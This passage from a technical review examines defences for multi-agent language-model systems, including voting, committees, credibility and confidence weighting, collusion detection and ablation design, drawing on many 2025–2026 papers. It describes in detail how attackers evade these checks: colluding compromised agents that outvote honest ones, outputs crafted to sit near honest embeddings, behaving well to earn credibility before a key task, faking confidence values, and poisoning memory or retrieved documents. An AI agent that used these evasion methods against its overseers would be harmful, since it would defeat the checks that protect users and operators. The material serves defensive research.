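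In one test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, attempted 30 tasks in a text-based household, such as finding and moving objects. Agreement between rewordings separated its successes from its failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But the model completed the same 11 tasks with or without the method. In a longer test, it succeeded in the same 33 of 90 runs either way, although the method made 4.3 times as many calls. Sethi did not record how often the method replaced an action, so it is unclear whether the replacements failed or were rare.

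Low agreement was also a good reason to abstain. The system was right on 83.5% of 236 tasks, with four samples each. Keeping only the 142 answers with the highest agreement raised accuracy to 97.3% but withheld 94 answers, about 59 of which were right. Sethi chose how many answers to keep after seeing the results and did not test a threshold on new data, so the figures show how well agreement ranked the answers but not how a fixed threshold would perform.

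The evidence on recovering correct answers is much weaker. In a controlled comparison, Sethi ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 60 school mathematics problems and 60 household tasks, using a single answer, several kinds of voting and three methods that could replace an answer when agreement was low. A single answer was right on 56 of the mathematics problems, and the three replacement methods never replaced one. Only one problem went from wrong to right under any method. The model gave different answers to identical requests on that problem, so the change was most likely due to chance.

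The mathematics test could not have shown that replacement works, because a statistically significant result required at least six corrected problems and there were only four errors. A designer can check for this problem before running an experiment by counting the errors the system makes without the method.

On the household tasks, a single attempt succeeded 86.7% of the time. Voting did best, at 93.3%, by drawing two samples at each step and up to two more if they disagreed. The replacement methods reached 90.0% to 91.7%, but they changed only 1.3% to 4.3% of decisions, and voting also solved every task they gained over a single attempt. Each method ran each task only once, so even the voting result needs repeating, and none of these tests involved an attacker.

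### A committee of seven models

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a committee to defend models that judge other models' answers. Each member responds to the request separately. A program extracts a verdict from each response, and the majority verdict wins. If that verdict's share of the vote is below a threshold, the system flags the request for a person to review.

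Each attack used up to 1,000 calls to search for wording that would change the judge's score by at least two points or reverse its choice between two answers.

| Judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

The fall from 73.8% to 19.3% is the difference between the most vulnerable single model and the largest committee. The largest committee's figure is only 23.6 percentage points lower than Claude 3 Opus's, and the committee of three is not clearly better than Claude 3 Opus alone. Maloyan suggests that the committee works because an attack tuned to one model often fails on another. Between open models, attacks transferred 50.5% to 62.6% of the time.

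These results measure the majority vote, so they do not show how many more attacks the agreement threshold would have caught or how many requests it would have sent to a person.

Maloyan puts the committee's loss of utility at about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 but reports no measurement to support this. The paper divides the gain in robustness (0.55) by the sum of lost utility (0.02) and added delay (0.08), for a ratio of about 5.5. Delay is the only overhead included in this calculation, although the committee also makes about seven times as many calls.

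### Defences that make agents less cooperative

A defence can also reduce utility by making agents refuse legitimate requests from one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a message intended to make the group cause an explosion, which the agents could pass on to one another. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, using five OpenAI models from 2024.

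The researchers tested two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to each agent's prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious request safely. Each defence had a passive version, which encouraged agents to refuse malicious requests, and an active version, which also encouraged them to stop the requests from spreading. To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often the agents followed them.

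| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Some losses were much larger than the average. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but followed only 16.7% of the harmless instructions, down from 91.7%. On average, the vaccines barely reduced the share of harmless instructions that agents followed, so extra security does not always reduce cooperation. However, following odd instructions is only a rough measure of how well agents work together, and newer models may respond differently.

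None of these defences compared agents' answers, but the test for lost cooperation is also useful for agreement checks. Honest agents are likely to differ more on unusual requests than on routine ones, so a threshold set on routine requests could raise many false alarms on unusual ones. The held-out set should include unusual but legitimate requests, and the designer should report the false alarm rate on these separately.

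### Calls, delay and money

Sethi recorded the number of calls and the total cost for each method. The table converts the costs to 1,000 tasks.

| Method | Calls per mathematics problem | Cost per 1,000 | Calls per household task | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1.0 | $0.15 | 6.3 | $0.13 |
| Four votes | 4.0 | $0.62 | 25.3 | $0.51 |
| Two votes, up to four if they disagree | 2.0 | $0.30 | 13.9 | $0.28 |

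Starting with two votes and adding more only if they disagreed cost roughly half as much as always using four, and accuracy was no lower. However, if the first two votes make the same mistake, no more are added, so this method is riskier when an attacker may have influenced both.

These are short tasks on a cheap model. In a small pilot, the same mathematics runs cost about 12 times as much on an Anthropic model as on DeepSeek. Long agent runs can involve hundreds of calls, which would multiply the cost further.

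If the agents run in parallel, the delay depends on the slowest one. For example, if each of seven agents independently takes more than ten seconds on 5% of requests, the chance that at least one does so on a given request is 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). The designer can set a time limit and treat late answers as missing.

Human review can cost far more than the extra calls. If a person spends five minutes on each of the 66 flags in the base-rate example, the review takes 5.5 hours per 1,000 outputs, or about 19 minutes for each attack caught. At $30 an hour, the 5.5 hours cost $165, compared with $0.47 for the three extra votes per mathematics problem. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 2% would save about two and a half hours of review, and the money saved could pay for many more calls.

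## Attackers who imitate or outnumber the honest agents

An attacker who knows that a system compares its agents' answers can make a compromised output resemble the honest ones closely enough to pass the check. An attacker who controls several agents can make them agree with each other, which makes the honest agents look like the outliers.

### Compromised outputs that resemble honest ones

Many checks compare messages by their embeddings. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) proves that such a check must accept even a false message if its embedding is close enough to that of an honest message.

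The proof covers any detector that turns an embedding into a score and accepts the message if the score is zero or more. Let γ be the lowest score of any honest message, and let L be the most that the score can change per unit of distance between embeddings. A message at distance d from an honest one then scores at least γ − Ld, which is zero or more whenever

d ≤ γ / L

With γ = 2 and L = 4, for example, the detector accepts every message within 0.5 of an honest one.

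Training a detector on obvious attacks can make this region larger. If the attackers in the training set write long persuasive speeches and the honest agents write short factual answers, the detector can separate them with a wide margin γ without learning the boundary of honest messages. If the same kind of attacker then has a low success rate in testing, that may be only because it was easy to recognize.

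The theorem does not show that a message so close to an honest one can still mislead anyone. To test that, Zhang and colleagues built three kinds of attacker. One changes its position gradually over several rounds, another puts a short misleading part inside mostly honest text, and the third encourages the honest agents to disagree. The third is especially hard to handle with an agreement score, because no threshold works well when honest answers vary widely.

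Zhang and colleagues propose a defence based on how uncertain the model is as it writes. The defence calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for each next token, which is high when the model is unsure, and averages the highest values in each message. It then either withholds messages with high uncertainty or shows the receiving agents each message's confidence score and tells them to discount messages with lower scores.

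This made the systems more robust, but the signal weakened as agents repeated the false content to each other, and faster when more of them were connected. The check therefore works best in the first round. It also needs token probabilities from a source that the attacker cannot alter. A compromised agent can still be confident, for example when it copies a false temperature from a poisoned page instead of guessing one.

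### Compromised agents that agree with each other

In the example of five agents looking up a part's maximum temperature, suppose an attacker controls three of them and makes each one answer 210°C. The two honest agents both answer 120°C. With a threshold of 0.3, the leave-one-out score flags exactly the wrong agents:

| Agents | Answer | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three compromised | 210°C | 2/4 = 0.50 | Passed |
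| Two honest | 120°C | 1/4 = 0.25 | Flagged |

If the system drops the flagged answers and recalculates the score, the remaining agents are unanimous. It would be better for a person to check the flagged answers against the data sheet, because finding that both outliers were right would be strong evidence that something is wrong with the majority.

Colluding agents can also do a lot of damage as a minority. Suppose five agents answer an open-ended question and two of them are compromised. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently, and an honest agent's wrong answer never matches anyone else's. If the two compromised agents give different wrong answers, the right answer gets the most votes whenever at least two honest agents are right, which happens 89.6% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins only if all three honest agents are right, which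 happens 51.2% of the time. The vote is tied in another 38.4% of cases, and the compromised agents' answer wins in the remaining 10.4%.

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of collusion in groups of five language-model agents with two attackers. Independent attackers spread false facts or took on disruptive personalities. Colluding attackers endorsed each other's claims, worked together to discredit one honest agent, or rejected whatever the honest agents wrote. The table shows the average attack success rate across five question sets for the most successful independent tactic and the most successful colluding tactic.

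| Model | Independent attackers | Colluding attackers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 54.4% |

Some of the difference may come from the tactics themselves, because the independent and colluding attackers did not use the same arguments.

Collusion had a smaller effect in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which also used two attackers among five agents, with three models and three sets of 400 multiple-choice questions. The cooperative attackers read each other's messages and adapted to them. Their average attack success rate was 67.2%, compared with 61.4% for independent attackers, and the share of questions the group got right fell from 35.7% to 30.3%. In the abstract, the drop in accuracy is given as a relative drop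 of 5.34%, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the relative drop is 15%.

Luo and colleagues also tried GroupGuard's style of collusion, which averaged 64.2%, less than three points above the independent attackers. One likely reason for the small gap is that the attackers in this study aimed for a wrong answer chosen in advance. If the independent attackers shared that target, cooperation could improve only their arguments.

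Even the independent attackers, with only two of the five votes, succeeded more than half the time. They probably often did so by persuading honest agents during the discussion. With Qwen-Plus as the model, the unprotected group's accuracy fell with every round. An honest majority at the start is therefore not enough if the system compares answers only after the discussion.

### Why a different voting rule cannot help

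Once most agents are compromised, changing how the system counts their answers does not solve the problem. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any rule that uses only final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike.

Suppose five agents choose between two answers, A and B, and A is right. If two compromised agents choose B and the other three choose A, a rule that resists a compromised minority must usually pick A. If three agents are compromised instead, A gets two votes and B gets three. This is the same pattern with the names of the answers swapped, so the rule must usually pick B, which is wrong.

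A system can overcome this limit only by considering more than how many agents gave each answer, such as the reasoning behind the answers or the agents' past records.

| Repair | Extra information it uses | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns to write one answer | Reasoning | Mistakes that a later agent can correct | Compromised agents follow their instructions too firmly |
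| Credibility scores | Past performance | A reliable judge and agents that stay the same over time | An attacker behaves well until an important task |
| Confidence probes | The model's internal state | Access to the model and labelled examples | A compromised agent is confidently wrong |
| Interaction monitoring | Who supports or attacks whom | A full record of messages | Colluders behave like ordinary agents |
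| Sentence checking | A verifier's knowledge | A verifier that the attacker does not control | The verifier does not know the facts |

### Taking turns to write one answer

Liu and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that consults five agents about a hotel. Three have private instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel, which has too few rooms for the group. The other two notice the shortage but lose the vote, because the voting rule doesn't factor in their objection.

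Liu and colleagues instead propose that the agents take turns adding up to 100 tokens to one unfinished answer. An honest agent can write that the hotel is too small, and the next agent has to continue from text that contains this objection. The system produces five answers this way and picks the most common one.

They compared this with ordinary voting using five models on six sets of mathematics and logic problems. The compromised agents received either a confident claim that a particular wrong answer was right or a direct command to choose it. The table shows accuracy averaged over all models and problem sets.

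| Compromised agents (of five) | Voting, confident claim | Taking turns, confident claim | Voting, direct command | Taking turns, direct command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 86.3% | 86.1% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 74.2% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 57.4% | 8.0% | 16.7% |

With three compromised agents, taking turns raised accuracy by 28 points against the confident claim and 29 against the command. The largest improvement was for Llama-3.3-70B on a task of tracking objects as people swap them. In that case, the confident claim reduced the accuracy of voting to 0.8%, while taking turns reached 89.1%.

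Against direct commands, however, the groups that took turns still got more than half the questions wrong with three compromised agents. Some models gained almost nothing from taking turns. Qwen3-30B averaged 36.7% that way and 35.8% when voting.

Taking turns can also do harm when most agents are honest. With two agents under direct command, it lowered average accuracy by almost 11 points. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 99.2% of a set of simple ordering puzzles by voting but only 60.9% by taking turns. Two compromised agents control only two of the five answers in a vote, but they write part of every answer when the agents take turns.

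A designer rarely knows how many agents an attacker will control. Against direct commands, taking turns gained 29 points when three agents were compromised but lost 11 when two were. If those were the only possibilities, taking turns would be worth using when a three-agent compromise was more than about a third as likely as a two-agent one. That condition is most plausible when all the agents read the same documents.

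A small experiment with 32 questions helps explain how an honest minority can prevail. After each turn, Liu and colleagues measured how strongly an uncompromised copy of the model favoured the right answer over the planted one. On average, an honest turn multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 1.42, and a compromised turn multiplied them by 0.95. A full round with two honest and three compromised turns therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.76 on average, but only 57% of rounds moved towards the right answer.

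Debate was much less effective than taking turns. Each agent wrote a complete answer, read the others' answers and then revised its own. Debate was only 4.0 points more accurate than voting with a compromised majority, and 5.2 points less accurate with a compromised minority. It could also use twice as many output tokens. Taking turns has the same output limit as voting, and took about 10% longer in a test with Mistral-Small on one set of hardware.

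These tasks suit the method because one correct line of arithmetic or logic can expose a mistake. The compromised agents also had fixed instructions and did not adapt when corrected. An attacker who expected corrections could prepare replies to them. An honest agent is also less able to expose a mistake when the question depends on a fact it cannot check.

A system that also needs an alarm should collect a separate answer from each agent before the agents write a joint one, because all five contribute to every joint answer.

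### Weighting agents by their past contributions

A credibility score gives more weight to agents that have helped the group before. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at 0.5 and update its score after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + η × c × r)

Here r is the reward for the group's answer, from −1 for a bad answer to 1 for a good one. c is the agent's contribution to that answer, and η is a learning rate that controls how quickly scores change.

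If the agents do not communicate, c can be a Shapley value, which averages how much the reward changes when the agent's answer is added to each possible combination of the others' answers. This takes too many calculations when agents communicate, because each combination could produce a different conversation, so a language model reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution instead.

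To see how the update works, take three colluding agents and two honest ones, with η = 0.5. The colluders win the first vote with a wrong answer, and a judge correctly sets r = −1. It estimates that each colluder contributed 0.3 and each honest agent 0.05. Each colluder's score falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.425, and each honest agent's falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.488. If the same thing keeps happening, the scores change as follows:

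| Questions answered | Each colluder | Each honest agent | Colluders' total weight | Honest agents' total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.488 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.361 | 0.475 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.463 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The system answers the first three questions wrongly, and the honest agents win from the fourth onwards. If the judge had rated the first answer as good by mistake, each colluder's score would have risen to 0.575 and each honest agent's to only 0.513. A judge that keeps making this mistake would strengthen the attacker's majority.

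Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on small models, with three adversaries among five agents and GPT-4o mini as the judge. In nearly every combination of model and task, accuracy was higher than with a coordinator that did not see the scores. Qwen2.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems, for example, rose from 65% to 75.5%. On a set of harder mathematics and statistics questions, the group still got most answers wrong, but its accuracy stayed around 31% with one to four adversaries, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%.

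Majority voting did better than credibility scores on the school mathematics problems, even though adversaries held three of the five votes. The simulated adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer after talking to the honest agents. Adversaries who colluded to always give the same wrong answer would have won every vote, so this result probably overstates how safe voting is.

Replacing GPT-4o mini with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the judge lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on the school mathematics problems by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini judged programming answers too poorly for the method to work. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge strong enough to fix this might do better by answering the question itself. A designer could instead base the rewards on later results, such as whether a customer returned a part.

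An attacker can also exploit the scores by behaving well at first. With η = 0.5, an agent that contributes 0.2 to each of eight good answers raises its score from 0.5 to above 1, where the system would have to cap it. The agent could then use its extra weight on one important task, such as approving a large payment. Past performance also gives little warning when a reliable agent reads a poisoned document for the first time. A high credibility score should therefore not exempt an agent from checks before an irreversible action.

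### Weighting agents by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* that their method works when six of seven agents are malicious, a fault rate of 85.7%. The classical Byzantine limit allows only two of seven.

Their method first lets each agent adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. In the paper's example, two agents answer "1" with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third answers "2" with a confidence of 0.8. The group chooses "2" because 0.8 is higher than the average of 0.5 for "1".

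Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. They either asked the agent to state a number between 0 and 1 or used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. They trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong. The table shows the share of agents with the right answer before and after the process when all seven could communicate with each other.

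| Confidence measure | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Safety questions, before | Safety questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 70.0% | 90.0% | 25.7% | 30.0% |
| Internal probe | 14.3% | 100% | 14.3% | 100% |

The probe's results are consistent with the Byzantine limit because the two rest on different assumptions. The classical result guarantees agreement whatever the traitors do, including when they lie about their confidence. The probe method assumes that a trusted component measures every agent's confidence and that right answers receive higher values than wrong ones. If both hold, one honest agent can outweigh any number of malicious ones.

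The same rule becomes very fragile if an attacker can fake the confidence value. Because it averages confidence instead of adding it up, one malicious agent reporting 0.99 would beat six honest agents each reporting 0.9. An attacker who supplies the agent's model, or runs the server that hosts it, might be able to fake the value.

The tests were also easier than one would expect from the 85.7% figure. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. Even a perfect score on ten questions is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of the agents were right before the process began. That figure could not have exceeded 14.3% if all six malicious agents had given wrong answers, so many of the supposedly malicious agents were answering correctly. The probe test was stricter in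 this respect because it started at 14.3%.

Using the agents' stated confidence could reduce accuracy. In a tree-shaped network, it lowered the share of agents with the right answer to the safety questions from 20.0% to 8.6%. Designers should therefore not let an agent's stated confidence determine its weight.

Attention-based trust scoring uses another internal signal, the receiving agent's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. The method judges a message by the pattern of these weights as the agent reads it. The score does not depend on how many other agents repeat the message, so it does not automatically favour a compromised majority. Like the probe, the method needs access to the model's internals, and a pattern that identifies one kind of attack may not identify another.

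### Looking for collusion and checking each claim

The way agents treat each other may reveal which ones are colluding. In GroupGuard, an auditor labels every message as supporting another agent, questioning one or simply giving information. It then looks for groups whose members often support each other and attack outsiders.

Honest agents that have found the right answer may also support each other and question the rest. GroupGuard therefore gives suspects a second test, a set of multiple-choice questions chosen so that honest and malicious agents tend to answer differently. It blocks all further messages from agents that fail. For attackers who endorsed each other's claims, adding this test raised detection accuracy from 63.4% to 83.2%. Across all the models and kinds of collusion, average accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 88.0%.

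Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could imitate normal interactions to avoid suspicion. An attacker that recognizes the test questions could evade them in a similar way. The questions may also miss an agent that has only read a poisoned document, because that agent has no malicious aim to reveal.

Luo and colleagues' defence, called STAR, checks what the agents claim instead of how they behave. A language model reads each message sentence by sentence, marks false statements and gives its confidence in each judgement. STAR adds up the confidence values for the statements marked false. If the total exceeds a threshold, STAR corrects the agent's message before the others read it and excludes the agent from the final vote.

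Most of the benefit came from correcting the messages. The table shows the average share of questions the group answered correctly under the cooperative attack.

| Defence | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Exclude suspects from the vote only | 42.5% |
| Correct their messages only | 62.7% |
| Both | 69.6% |

Attackers may persuade some honest agents before the vote, and removing the attackers' own votes does not undo that. STAR used about twice as many tokens as the unprotected system. It identified more than 70% of the malicious agents in every test, but this figure does not measure how many honest agents it flagged.

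A compromised majority cannot outvote the verifier, but the verifier can make mistakes. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, it correctly marked a sentence as false but with a confidence of only 0.4, so a threshold above that would have missed an agent whose only error was that sentence. Like any checking agent, it also needs the original data sheet to judge a claim about a particular part.

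## Measuring the protection lost when the score is switched off

An ablation of the agreement score repeats the same attacks with the score switched off but the agents and other defences, such as filters and policies, still in place. It is easy to remove more than the score by accident, for example the extra agents.

### What to remove and what to keep

Five conditions separate the effect of the score from the effects of the extra agents and the other defences:

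| Condition | Agents | Agreement score | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | Off | Off |
| Undefended group | 5 | Off | Off |
| Score alone | 5 | On | Off |
| Score off | 5 | Off | On |
| Full defence | 5 | On | On |

The difference between the full defence and the score-off condition measures what the score adds to the finished system. The difference between a single agent and the undefended group measures the effect of adding four agents without a score. The extra agents may correct mistakes, but they also give an attacker more places to introduce them. Comparing the full defence with a single agent mixes all these effects. For example, Maloyan's test of a seven-model committee against single models changed the number of models and introduced voting at the same time.

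In one condition of their credibility score tests, Ebrahimi and colleagues hid the scores from the coordinator and changed nothing else. Their single-agent baseline, however, took its answer from one honest agent after all the agents had talked. The adversaries could already have persuaded that agent, so the baseline does not show how well an agent does alone.

The designer must also decide how the pipeline picks an answer when the score is off. If it uses a majority vote, agreement still protects the pipeline. In the yes/no example with five agents, the check flags the same answers that a majority vote rejects, so an ablation that kept the vote could make the score look worthless. A cleaner test passes on the answer of one agent, chosen beforehand, while the other four still run.

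A score also stops some attacks by withholding outputs at all. If 20% of attacks succeed with the score off, withholding a random 15% of outputs would lower the success rate to 17%. A control that withholds outputs at random, as often as the score does, shows how much of the protection comes from withholding alone.

If the comparison comes at the end of the pipeline, the agents need to run only once, because the designer can apply different rules to the same saved outputs. *SMSR* (2026), a defence against poisoned entries in an agent's memory, did this with five responses to each question. The attack succeeded in 93.3% of 15 scenarios when the system counted responses with exactly the same text, but in only 13.3% when it counted responses with the same verdict. Exact matching favoured the attacker because the attacker's claim tended to come out in the same words each time, while the wording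 of the honest responses varied.

The 13.3% rate was two successes out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 38%. Over 450 runs, the rate was 37.8%. There was no comparable set of 450 runs for exact matching, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

When the score is used to check messages at a handoff between agents, measuring its effect requires new runs, because holding back a message changes what the later agents read. The designer should first test the system with the score on and off against identical attacks, so that only the score differs, and then repeat the test with attacks tuned to each condition.

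### A worked ablation

Suppose a designer runs 200 attacks in each of the four conditions with five agents and gets these results:

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Undefended group | 60% |
| Score alone | 25% |
| Score off | 20% |
| Full defence | 8% |

Switching off the score in the full defence raises the attack success rate from 8% to 20%, so the score adds 12 points of protection to the other defences. Used alone, the score lowers the rate by 35 points, from 60% to 25%. The average of these two reductions, 23.5 points, is the score's Shapley value. The other defences lower the rate by 17 points when added to the score and by 40 points alone, so their Shapley value is 28.5 points. The two values add up to the full reduction of 52 points.

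The score is worth less as an addition because the other defences stop many of the same attacks. If neither protection causes attacks that would otherwise fail, the 60 successful attacks in every 100 divide as follows:

| What stops the attack | Attacks per 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the score | 12 |
| Only the other defences | 17 |
| Either one | 23 |
| Neither | 8 |

The 12-point figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to keep the score in the current system. If an attacker learns to evade the other defences, the score could be worth up to 35 points, because it would be the only remaining protection against the 23 attacks that either it or the other defences can stop. The average, 23.5 points, divides the credit fairly between them, but it does not predict how much protection is lost when the designer removes either one.

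STAR's results show the same overlap in a real system. Based on the four accuracy figures that Luo and colleagues report, excluding suspected agents from the vote raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points alone but by only 6.9 when added to message correction. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests two of its components separately on one benchmark. Attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time against a guard that inspects each agent's inputs and tool calls, and 36.6% of the time against checks of whether messages fit the agents' tasks and roles. This shows which component does better alone, but not how much either adds to the other.

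An experiment that leaves out one of the four conditions cannot show both values. *PlanFlip* (2026), a study of attacks on the planning stage, tested a pipeline with a critic agent and added defences, with only the critic, and with neither, but not with only the defences. Every attack succeeded when the pipeline had neither. The critic alone reduced the attack success rate to 69% with one model and 4% with another. Adding the defences to the critic made no difference with GPT-4o, but they might still have helped without a critic.

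The 12-point gap in the worked example is also uncertain. If the attacks in the two conditions are separate samples, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.08, p₂ = 0.20 and n = 200, the margin of error is 0.067, or about 7 percentage points, so the score could be adding about 5 to 19 points of protection. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require about 1,000 attacks in each condition.

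Running every attack in both conditions usually gives a narrower margin. Suppose the 200 attacks come out like this:

| | Succeeds with the score on | Fails with the score on |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the score off | 12 | 28 |
| Fails with the score off | 4 | 156 |

The score stopped 28 attacks but let in four that failed without it, for a net gain of 24 attacks, or 12 points. The margin of error on that gain is now about 5 points. McNemar's test uses only the 32 attacks whose outcome changed. If the score had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 4 would occur about once in 50,000 tests.

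The designer should read the four new successes one by one, as the score can discard the honest answer when compromised agents outnumber honest ones. Some outcomes will also change by chance, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the full defence twice shows how often that happens.

### Attack success, utility and false alarms

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested defences for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They ran each question four times, covering every combination of clean or poisoned documents with the defence on or off. They counted the attacks that a defence prevented separately from those it introduced.

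One defence, TrustRAG, filters documents and resolves conflicts between them. With one poisoned passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses without TrustRAG. Switching it on removed the answer from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. With clean documents, switching it on increased the number of responses containing the attacker's answer by 12.

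Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed pairs and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the new failures. In the other 14 apparent new failures, the response mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. A language model used as a judge classified 35 responses as endorsing the attacker's answer without TrustRAG and 11 with it. By the same measure, a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased endorsements from 35 to 61.

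The clean runs also help identify which failures the attack caused. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) runs each task with and without forged memories, using the same random seeds. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent acts safely in the clean run and does what the attacker wants in the poisoned one. It reports the false alarm rate separately.

The attack success rate alone can hide a large loss of utility. *AgentSentry* (2026) removes harmful instructions from the material an agent reads and then lets the agent continue. One ablation kept the detector but ended the task whenever it raised an alarm. No attack succeeded in 560 tasks with either version, but the version that ended tasks completed only 55.4% of them, fewer than the agent completed with no defence. The version that let the agent continue completed 207 more. Even zero successes leave some doubt, because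 an attack with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 6% chance of failing in all 560 tasks.

Detection accuracy is not a substitute for these measures either. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tested a defence called AcMAS, which finds malicious agents from their internal activations and corrects them:

| Version of AcMAS | Detection F1 | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.95 | 98% | 5% |
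| Without updates to the detector between rounds | 0.87 | 98% | 5% |
| Isolates detected agents instead of correcting them | 0.95 | 68% | 15% |

A less accurate detector gave the same protection as a more accurate one, but changing the response to detection tripled the attack success rate. The same could be true of an agreement score, so an ablation should use the pipeline's real response to a flag and run each task to the end. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a paper on a defence for groups of medical agents, measures both accuracy on clean cases and attack success as it removes each step of the defence. Its samples of 100 and 50 cases are too small to detect modest changes.

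Removing a component can also improve a system. In *POIROT* (2026), agents work out which of them caused a failure. Having each agent assess itself raised average accuracy by 8.6 points, sharing those assessments lowered it by 12.9, and letting the agents question each other added 0.4. The full procedure was never significantly better than self-assessment alone and was significantly worse in four of nine tests. Comparing only the full procedure with the starting point would not have shown that self-assessment helped.

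The ablation must not change how the answers are scored. When Jamshidi and colleagues removed the step that splits answers into claims, the hallucination score rose from 0.272 to 0.338. But they also use that step to score the answers, so the increase does not show that the answers became worse.

### PACT and separate origins of evidence

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, tested a check that counts separate origins of evidence instead of matching outputs. Their system, PACT, decides whether a robot may carry out an action such as handing an object to a person. If four prompts about one camera image give the same answer, all four answers still rest on that one image. They prove that no rule can tell from the outputs' values alone whether matching outputs share a source, because two identical outputs look the same whether they come from one image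 or two. PACT therefore needs a record of where each output came from.

It uses this record as follows:

1. It groups outputs that share an origin, either directly or through a chain of other outputs.
2. For each possible action, it keeps the smallest amount of evidence that any output in the group provides.
3. It adds up the amounts from different groups and selects the action with the most evidence.
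4. It checks whether the action meets the conditions for release. One of these, the corroboration check, concerns the number of separate origins.

For example, suppose two outputs from one camera provide 6 and 4 units of evidence for a handover, and an output from another camera provides 5. PACT's total is 4 + 5 = 9, while counting every output separately gives 15. Extra copies of any of these outputs leave PACT's total at 9 if the record gives the copies the same origin. Even a new and better-informed output cannot increase its group's evidence.

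The main test used 31,200 simulated handover decisions with constructed evidence from three sources: a spoken command, the geometry of the handover and the risk along the robot's path. Geometry and risk shared an origin, so the three sources had only two separate origins. In 2,400 cases, all three confidently supported the same wrong action. The corroboration check sends a decision to a person for confirmation when three sources confidently agree but have fewer than three separate origins. With the check off, the system allowed all 2,400 wrong actions, which is 7.7% of all decisions.

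Jin and colleagues built those cases to trigger the check. Because the cases had only two origins, three confident sources could never pass the check, whether they were right or wrong. The result so far confirms that the rule works as written, but not that it distinguishes true agreement from false. The rule also depends entirely on the record of origins. When Jin and colleagues assigned the same evidence to three origins, the system admitted the wrong actions.

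They also varied the check and the grouping together. The table shows the average share of admitted actions that were wrong when the system admitted between 10% and 39% of all decisions.

| Test cases | Corroboration check | Each output counted separately | Outputs grouped by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Off | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| All | On | 15.2% | 8.6% |
| Without the 2,400 built cases | On or off | 12.5% | 6.9% |

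Without the constructed cases, switching the check on or off made no difference. Grouping by origin still reduced errors by 5.6 points, but this depended on ranking decisions by their total evidence. With other rankings, PACT did worse than most of the methods it was compared with. Before the release checks, even PACT's own ranking was no better than chance, with an average error of 62.9% compared with 61.7% for a random order.

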